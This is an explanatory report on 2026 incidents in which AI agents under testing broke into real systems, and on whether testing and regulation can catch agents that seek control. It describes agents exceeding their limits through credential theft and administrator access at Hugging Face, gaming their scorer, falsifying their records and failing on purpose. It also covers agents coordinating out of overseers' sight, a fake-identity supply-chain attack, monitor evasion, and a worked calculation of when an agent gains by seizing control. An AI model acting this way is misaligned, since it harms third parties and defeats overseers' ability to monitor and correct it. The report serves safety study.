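By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then, but the leaders who later handled the security response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

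On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package server. In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents carried on until 4 July, when their heavy use of the server caused an outage. OpenAI then took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Rebuilding it also erased the agents' messages. The tests restarted on 7 July.

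By the end of 8 July, the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them with the others. The next day, agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems for the first time. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of those systems to having administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of computers managed together).

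By 13 July, the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had taken credentials for its cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They had also taken a limited amount of private data and copied some of it into public datasets. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's live service.

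### How the attack came to light

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced three days later that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model had caused them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

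OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters and obtained credentials for the service that stores its secrets. They also set up connections that may have exposed a small part of the company's internal infrastructure to the internet. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model from the one mainly responsible for the July attack. They had found material that earlier agents left in storage and used it to regain administrator access to the package server.

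Unusual account activity triggered an alert that day, and this time OpenAI began stopping the tests. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, ten days after its agents first ran commands at Hugging Face.

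Cleaning up took longer. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job using that family of models, but it later found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. The oversight looks like an ordinary gap in record-keeping. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products.

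### How the agents worked together

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, gives the fullest account of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

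The board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent shared its notes with the new one, which became the board's main coordinator. METR estimates that this coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its share began closer to 20 per cent and fell to about 5 per cent as other coordinators took over during the attack.

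The coordinator influenced more agents than it sent assignments to, because the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15 to 49 per cent, but even 15 per cent of the 1,200 agents would be 180.

The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their chances of passing. One reluctant agent received a message saying that it had already spoiled its score, but that the information it could provide would save hundreds of others. It decided to go ahead, although METR couldn't confirm that it did. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, an encouraging message made no difference. Persuasion may have worked better here because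 the agents already shared a problem and expected to gain from one another's discoveries.

Agents could also mistake another agent's message for permission. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

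The agents often failed to coordinate. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others on the board about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before carrying it out. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR still believes the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time.

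Nobody at OpenAI is known to have deliberately stopped the attack. At about 1.30 a.m. on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board simultaneously stopped running, and by early that morning the attack's 11 most important coordinators had all stopped. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

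### What the agents were after

The agents were mostly trying to pass their test. They needed only four hours to find a way to produce the flag for any task (Greenblatt, 2026). They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, which they wrongly thought would also check how they had found the flag.

METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

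| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

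METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The most common reason would still rank first if a fair number of them were wrong, but the smaller counts are less certain.

Impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent, and gave some agents far more computation than its customers can use. These agents had days to look for another way to pass, whereas an agent with a small budget might have failed and stopped.

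Cohen and colleagues predicted that an advanced agent would interfere with the process that supplies its reward. These agents tried to do so by substituting easier targets, influencing the scorer and making their own records look honest. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain output that an agent falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent succeed in rewriting earlier parts of its record. But overseers need records that agents can't alter, so even small successes are a serious warning.

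The agents also investigated the scorer in a way that Cohen and colleagues don't consider in their argument. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, so an agent acting alone couldn't learn from the result. In a group, one agent could submit early and arrange for information to reach the others. The group lost one agent's score by doing this, whereas a single agent would have lost everything it was trying to gain. At least one such experiment revealed part of how the scorer ran.

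These sacrifices are hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own reward, although many of the volunteers believed they had already lost their chance of passing and so had little to lose. Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some described this as altruistic. Others put their own scores first. The agent that invented the early-submission experiment removed its own version minutes before it finished, because it thought the risk to its score was too high.

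None of the reasons METR found amounted to a plan for lasting power. Two-thirds of the agents in the sample sought infrastructure or credentials, as the argument about instrumental goals would predict, but only for use during the test. Some kept working for days on what they thought the scorer required, which is long for an agent but still within a single task. This behavior is more consistent with taking control of almost anything useful for finishing a task than with planning for the years afterwards.

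### Agents that refused

Some agents left the message board after seeing what was happening. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and decided not to join. A few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. One agent asked the group for permission to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

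That veto is odd because the agent that proposed the email was using a computer it had no right to use, and the agent that rejected the email had found the exposed Hugging Face credentials. METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but rarely changed what they were doing because of it. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

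No agent in METR's dataset told a human. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. Some raised the alarm on the message board instead, where most readers were taking part themselves. The agents' restraint therefore did almost nothing for human oversight. An obvious way to contact a person might have helped the few that considered it, but it wouldn't have changed what the majority did, because they never thought of telling a human.

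### What the outside investigators couldn't check

OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read came from its last week. This period excluded the notes in May and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, for which OpenAI is the only source. The agreed questions also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last question matters most for the argument about lasting control, because the investigators found no plan for it but couldn't test what the agents would have done with more time or a different goal.

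The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to ask staff for data instead of searching the company's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says no redactions other than those it notes removed anything important to its conclusions. METR also says it considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

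The evidence was also hard to read because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The researchers relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summarised a deceptive change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was malicious. METR couldn't rule out that its analysis agents had deliberately misled it. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's own records also document the break-in, so the basic facts don't depend on these agents, but the accounts of motives and deception deserve more caution.

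Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also didn't publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR saw the instructions and reports that they clearly told agents to use only the specified flaw. But without the exact wording, outsiders can't rerun the same test or judge how much the prompt pushed the agents to keep trying.

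### The UK AI Security Institute's case

At the end of July, AISI found that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. The agents' job was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The five other models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was.

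That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but says several attempts came close to succeeding.

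Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them. AISI had started these agents separately, but as in the OpenAI case, one agent's work helped others.

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agents hadn't broken out of the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. Nobody had told them to avoid the internet or leave real people alone.

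The set-up explains part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It is also unclear when the agent understood that its actions were real, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) points out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, later replayed the case and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated.

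### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic disclosed a milder set of cases on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
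- using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and said the cases had minimal effects. Outsiders can't easily check that assessment because the company didn't name the organisations and left out many details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

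Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online. As usual in such tests, the models lacked the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models.

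Anthropic announced three of these cases on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic says that each case involved one Claude instance that kept to its assigned exercise, didn't coordinate with other agents and never hid evidence. In some cases, Claude tried to stop the task.

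Anthropic later reviewed its other internal tests for similar problems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had exploited various errors in how staff configured sandboxes, without compromising any outside system. The company also built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Warning shot, security failure or badly built test?

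OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent and asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

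Others thought OpenAI was making its failure sound impressive. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the company's disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI sells AI, so it can benefit from describing its models as unprecedentedly capable. But Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and had already concluded that an autonomous agent system carried it out. OpenAI's motives are therefore more reason to doubt its framing than to doubt what happened.

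Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to grouping the incidents together. He told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were online by accident, and AISI's was online on purpose. (A testing error gave Meta's model internet access, and it then exploited a weakness at another company.) Martin thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

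His criticism explains much of why the OpenAI incident became so large. The company had monitors that read agents' written reasoning but didn't run them on these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But staff had already seen warning signs in May and June, so more alerts might not have been enough without someone ready to stop the run.

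The developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets, given that AISI's test put no limits on internet access and ran with the model developers' filters off. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, defended the experiment in Scientific American as "good science and reasonable practice", but had a reservation about its monitoring. AISI accepts part of the criticism, saying it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner as models became more capable. It now requires a specific justification for allowing that access.

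Willison's explanation works well for the UK case, where no technical barrier separated the agents from the public. It works less well for OpenAI's agents, which broke through several barriers, or for the Anthropic cases from October that came from internal use rather than a test. A better-built test would have prevented most of the damage, but the agents would still have been willing to go beyond their task. OpenAI is right to call this a warning if the warning is about what agents will do to finish a job. The incidents provide much less evidence about whether agents want power to use later.

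### Which of the two routes did the agents take?

The cases provide evidence for both proposed routes out of human oversight, but in different amounts.

| Case | Control of infrastructure | Help from other agents or people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Administrator access at Hugging Face and in an OpenAI research cluster | About 1,200 agents shared work, and some recruited others |
| AISI, July | None over AISI's systems; an agent tried to get its code into a public project | A maintainer resisted pressure, but later agents reused accounts left for them |
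| Four Claude cyber tests | Unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems | None; each case involved a single Claude instance |
| Anthropic's October cases | Commands on a server and access to restricted data | None among the four kinds of behaviour |

The only infrastructure the agents reached was computing infrastructure. OpenAI's agents briefly had enough access to do Hugging Face serious harm, but they mostly used it to look for information about their test. They didn't quite form a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started every agent and knew that the tests were running. But OpenAI didn't know that the agents had started working together or what they were doing. Escaping oversight this way may be easier than starting a hidden agent, since the company has already supplied the computing power and permission to run.

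Real systems provided stronger evidence of delegation than any laboratory test. Agents divided up work, passed it to a better-resourced successor and persuaded others to take risks for the group. Yet nearly all ran on the same model, had similar tasks and belonged to one company, which could shut them all down once it understood what was happening. An agent that recruited helpers from other companies would be much harder to stop, but it would have to persuade agents that had no reason to care about its test. AISI's agent tried to recruit people who didn't share its goal, and they turned it down.

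Access also outlasted the agents that had gained it. The agents that regained control of OpenAI's package server on 19 July used material from an earlier run, and AISI's later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Neither case required a single agent with a plan lasting months. An agent that cares only about its current task can still leave credentials, accounts and instructions that make the next agent's escape easier, and stopping the first agent doesn't remove them.

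## Can testing show in advance whether an agent would take control?

Anthropic audits its models for misbehaviour before release, but those audits gave no warning of anything as severe as the incidents of 2026. Cohen and colleagues had argued in a 2024 *Science* article that testing would probably never uncover the dangerous tendencies of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent (LTPA), so they would rather stop developers from building one.

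Suppose the server company wants to know whether its agent would lock out the staff if it could. If the company gives the agent a real chance to do so and the agent takes it, the company may not get its servers back. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, warns that such a test could do irreversible harm. The company could stage a fake chance instead, but an agent that recognizes the test can behave well and wait for a real chance.

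The dilemma concerns what an agent would choose to do, which AISI considers significantly harder to test than what it can do. To test what it can do, a developer can ask the agent to break out of a sealed simulation and see how far it gets. If it tries and makes no progress, its motives matter less. But an agent can also fail on purpose, as one model in METR's report did to avoid suspicion.

### What the agent must be able to do

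To pass the tests and take control later, an agent needs a goal that extends beyond the tests, since an agent that cares only about its current task gains nothing by waiting. That goal has to survive any further training. The agent also has to suspect that an opportunity may be staged, and recognise a real one when it comes. Until then, it has to behave well every time and keep its plan out of any written reasoning that people or monitors read.

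The agent doesn't have to be certain which opportunities are tests. In the earlier example, an agent with 1,000 steps ahead of it earned 800 by complying and 891 on average by trying to seize control. Suppose that it earns nothing if the opportunity turns out to be a test, because people shut it down. If q is the probability that the opportunity is real, trying is better only when

891q > 800

which means that q must be above about 0.9. An agent that is 80 per cent sure the opportunity is real will still behave well. More realistic tests therefore might not expose this agent, but they could make it behave better in real use, because it would have more trouble telling real opportunities from staged ones. That protection would end once something convinced it that an opportunity was real.

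The penalty for failing matters a great deal. If people put the agent back to work after any failed attempt, it does better by trying whenever q is above about 0.045, so even an obvious test might catch it.

### Do models know when they are in a test?

Models increasingly write that they may be in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 did this more often as its reinforcement learning went on. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra recognised simulations so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replays of the UK incident. Agents can also find out who is testing them. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an open-source agent, OpenClaw, that worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox, despite some countermeasures, and inferred a human operator's identity.

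But models also mistake reality for a test. In one of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public site where programmers share Python code. In its reasoning, the model described 72 per cent of the results of its actions as part of a simulation, and only 1 per cent as clear signs of the real internet. Anthropic then showed the same results, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. The company suggests that models may tend to call their surroundings simulated because so many of their training environments are. An agent with that habit would be bad at recognising a real opportunity to take control.

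Thinking that a situation is fake can make a model's behaviour better or worse. If a model believes it is being tested for good behaviour, it has a reason to behave well, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which wrote that they were being tested in this way generally didn't attack. But a model may decide that attacking its targets is harmless if it believes they are simulated. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, the model treated the situation as fake in some way in every run with a severely harmful action. Counts of how often a model mentions testing are therefore hard to interpret unless they separate these two beliefs.

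Anthropic also tried to change Mythos 5's belief about whether the internet was real. It reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real or that it was fake. Signs of reality raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, and signs of fakery cut it to almost nothing. But the model acted outside its sandbox about 45 per cent of the time whether it saw signs of reality, signs of fakery or neither. Telling it bluntly that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

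Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it knew was real but assumed was part of the exercise. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business barely changed how often the model engaged its system (69 per cent before, 67 per cent after). A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would not have shown the effects of the banner and the note.

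### Replaying the UK incident

Agents on long tasks often replace the full record of their work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer, and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was an unrelated person and the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program imitated the responses it would have received. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

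With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But its attack rate didn't fall. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Asking a model what it thinks of an action is therefore a poor way to predict whether the model will take that action. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

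The agent in the dilemma would hold back in tests and attack when it became confident that the opportunity was real, but Mythos 5 attacked either way. The right simulated test could probably have revealed its recklessness in advance. Anthropic says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its rules. The audits seem to have failed because they didn't cover this situation, and there's little sign that the model was hiding anything from them.

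The replays are limited as forecasts because they start in the middle of an attack, a point that a model starting from scratch might never reach. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tends to continue what it has begun. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped it 90 per cent of the time when that was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. This effect of timing may also be why Anthropic's blunt statement, placed in the latest result, worked better than additions to a summary.

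### Why do newer models attack less?

Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better in the replays, and the researchers had no attacks by it to analyse. But it wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise tests.

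Anthropic has experimental evidence that training can help. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it on more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. Graders then scored, from 1 (best) to 10, how far the model twisted evidence to justify its preferred action. The average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version of Mythos 5.

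That is good evidence that the extra training changed something. But the scores come from simulations, so the training could partly have taught the model to recognise this kind of simulation. Researchers could compare the old and new models only in runs where neither mentions being tested, although a model may recognise a test without saying so in its output.

Different tests can also rank the same models differently. OpenAI reports that in its alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. UK AISI found that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software that other people rely on (supply-chain attacks) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be right, because a model can improve on most restrictions and get worse on one. In Astra's system card, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed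 failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Which setting predicts real use?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs in ChatGPT's production harness with its system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model), neither of which the July agents had.

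The July tests are therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT would attack somebody's servers for an ordinary customer. But even a large reduction may leave many cases. If a model compromised infrastructure in 20 per cent of test runs, a 100-fold drop would leave 0.2 per cent, or 2,000 runs in every million. OpenAI's post gives only the ratio, and its use of "can" suggests that the drop may be smaller in some conditions. The comparison also changes both the harness and the prompt, so it doesn't show which one matters, or whether a customer who wrote a different prompt would get the same protection.

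Models are also put to real use outside production. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was never meant for public release, and companies run their most capable models internally before customers get them. A test with few safeguards may be closer to how those models actually run. It makes sense to test an agent in each setting where it will work, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget, and to repeat the test when any of these change.

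Neither setting would show conclusively whether an agent was waiting for a chance to take control. A 100-fold drop is strong evidence about an agent that breaks rules to finish a task, because the production set-up evidently makes it break them less often. But an agent with a lasting aim might behave just as well in production because it expected people to be watching.

### Would weaker models reveal the danger first?

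One reply to Cohen and colleagues is that agents will learn to misbehave before they learn to hide it well. Weaker models should therefore show dangerous tendencies openly, and developers can then study the problem and change the training. This works only if models go through a period when they are capable enough to do something alarming but not to hide it, and if people act on what they see.

The 2026 incidents support much of this reply. Agents wrote openly about breaking rules, and their attempts to falsify records were mostly crude. Anthropic had also seen milder versions of the same behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials. Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, then found reasons to do it anyway in a simulated business. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents using a message board in May. Nobody drew the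 right conclusion from these early warnings in time.

They also gave little idea of how badly the next model would behave. Anthropic later gave eight models simulated hacking exercises that they couldn't solve without breaking the rules, and other coding tasks that they couldn't finish without going outside a sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other coding tasks |
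|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Someone who had run the hacking exercise on Opus 4.6 and 4.7 might have expected Mythos 5 to cause severe harm in about one run in five, but it did so in four in five. Results from the sandbox tasks would not have suggested that Mythos 5 was unusual. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the program running the exercises tried to draw out bad behaviour, but that affects every model in the table.

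Researchers can check whether a test works by giving it a model with a known problem. Anthropic did this with a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models in the table attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack attacked in 38 per cent of runs. The test can evidently detect a willingness to cheat. A harder check would use a model trained to hide that willingness whenever it suspected a test.

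There are signs that models may not stay easy to catch. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, though mostly when researchers told them to. A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the model has no apparent plan to do so. In the PyPI case, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's claims about a simulation misled it. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

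Training against failures that tests reveal could make the remaining failures harder to find. Anthropic now includes scenarios based on the 2026 incidents in its standard pre-release tests. If developers also train models on similar scenarios, a good score will show that the model has learned to behave well in those scenarios, but will be weaker evidence of how it will behave in new ones. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model writes this, because a safe agent and one waiting for a better chance to misbehave would both behave well.

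The reply is most convincing for recklessness in finishing a task, the kind of misbehaviour agents have already shown, because a model has no reason to hide recklessness until it learns that people object to it. An agent that wanted lasting control would have a reason to hide that aim from the start, and no incident so far has shown whether a weaker version of such an agent would reveal its aim.

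## What limits on such agents have been proposed, and would they work?

If no test can show whether a very capable agent would take control, governments could ban building one. Cohen and colleagues proposed such a ban in 2024 for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs). Governments would also tightly control the resources needed to build these agents and require reporting from developers.

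Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that he would relax the ban if researchers found a way to make such agents safe and a way to check that it had worked.

### Deciding which agents to ban

Cohen and colleagues propose judging an agent's capability by how it was trained, because a regulator can't wait to see whether it takes control. Their rule, quoted in Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, treats a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to take over infrastructure, then estimating how much computing power and what kind of training would produce them. Systems trained with clearly fewer resources would be exempt, as would systems that purely imitate people. Cohen calls computing power a crude measure and leaves the threshold open.

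Developers can calculate the computing power before they start. Training a standard language model takes roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens of training text)

operations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.6 × 10^25. This is above the 10^25 operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, but below the 10^26 that some researchers have recommended as a threshold for dangerous models. An agent can't lower the figure by behaving well, which is the measure's main advantage over testing.

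The amount of computation used to train an agent is a poor guide to what it can do. Osogami points out that thresholds based on training computation have little scientific basis, and that agents now get much of their planning ability from computation they do while working, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Better training methods also make a fixed threshold out of date. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, an agent that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25.

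The definition of an LTPA is also a problem because it depends on what developers designed the agent to do. Training usually rewards one task at a time, so a company could argue that its agent isn't a long-term planner even if customers run it for months. Under this interpretation, the ban probably wouldn't have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since investigators found no plan that went beyond the test. A broader interpretation, covering any agent trained to persist for days, would include them, but also many agents that people use for ordinary programming.

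Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless agents. He expects research to narrow the category of banned agents, but he is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary and thinks waiting for one would be too dangerous. His reasoning depends on the original argument, so someone who doubts that its six assumptions will all hold for a real agent has much less reason to accept a ban that also stops harmless agents.

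A ban in one country also wouldn't stop developers from building such agents in another. Cohen proposes restricting other countries' access to the necessary hardware, or signing treaties and verifying that everyone complies. MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risk, published an overview of possible verification methods in November 2024. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which inspectors could look for, but retraining an existing open-weight model to plan further ahead might take far fewer. For governments that aren't ready for a ban, Cohen suggests starting with export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests.

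### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami would regulate agents by how many actions they take on their own, regardless of how much computing power went into them. For the server agent, the company would first list the permitted actions, such as restarting a machine or installing an update. The company would count only actions that affect something outside the agent, not the agent's thinking. The agent could take up to T actions in a row before it had to stop or work under a person's close supervision.

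In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T actions once there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. The developer would submit its list of actions, its proposed limit and its evidence. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy. Describing the state of the world in which an agent acts is impractical for an agent on the open internet, and the rule doesn't require it.

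Testing every sequence is impossible, however. With 20 permitted actions, there are about 10^130 possible sequences of 100, so the evidence would come from a tiny sample. The tests could also miss an agent that was waiting to misbehave. Osogami himself notes that an agent could behave well until a set date, and its first T − 1 actions would then look as safe as a harmless agent's.

A limit on actions also depends on what counts as an action, since running a script may be one action or a thousand. Osogami leaves this open, along with how to make agents stop reliably at the limit. One suggestion is that agents count their own actions, but some of the July agents falsified their records, so it would be safer for the harness to keep count.

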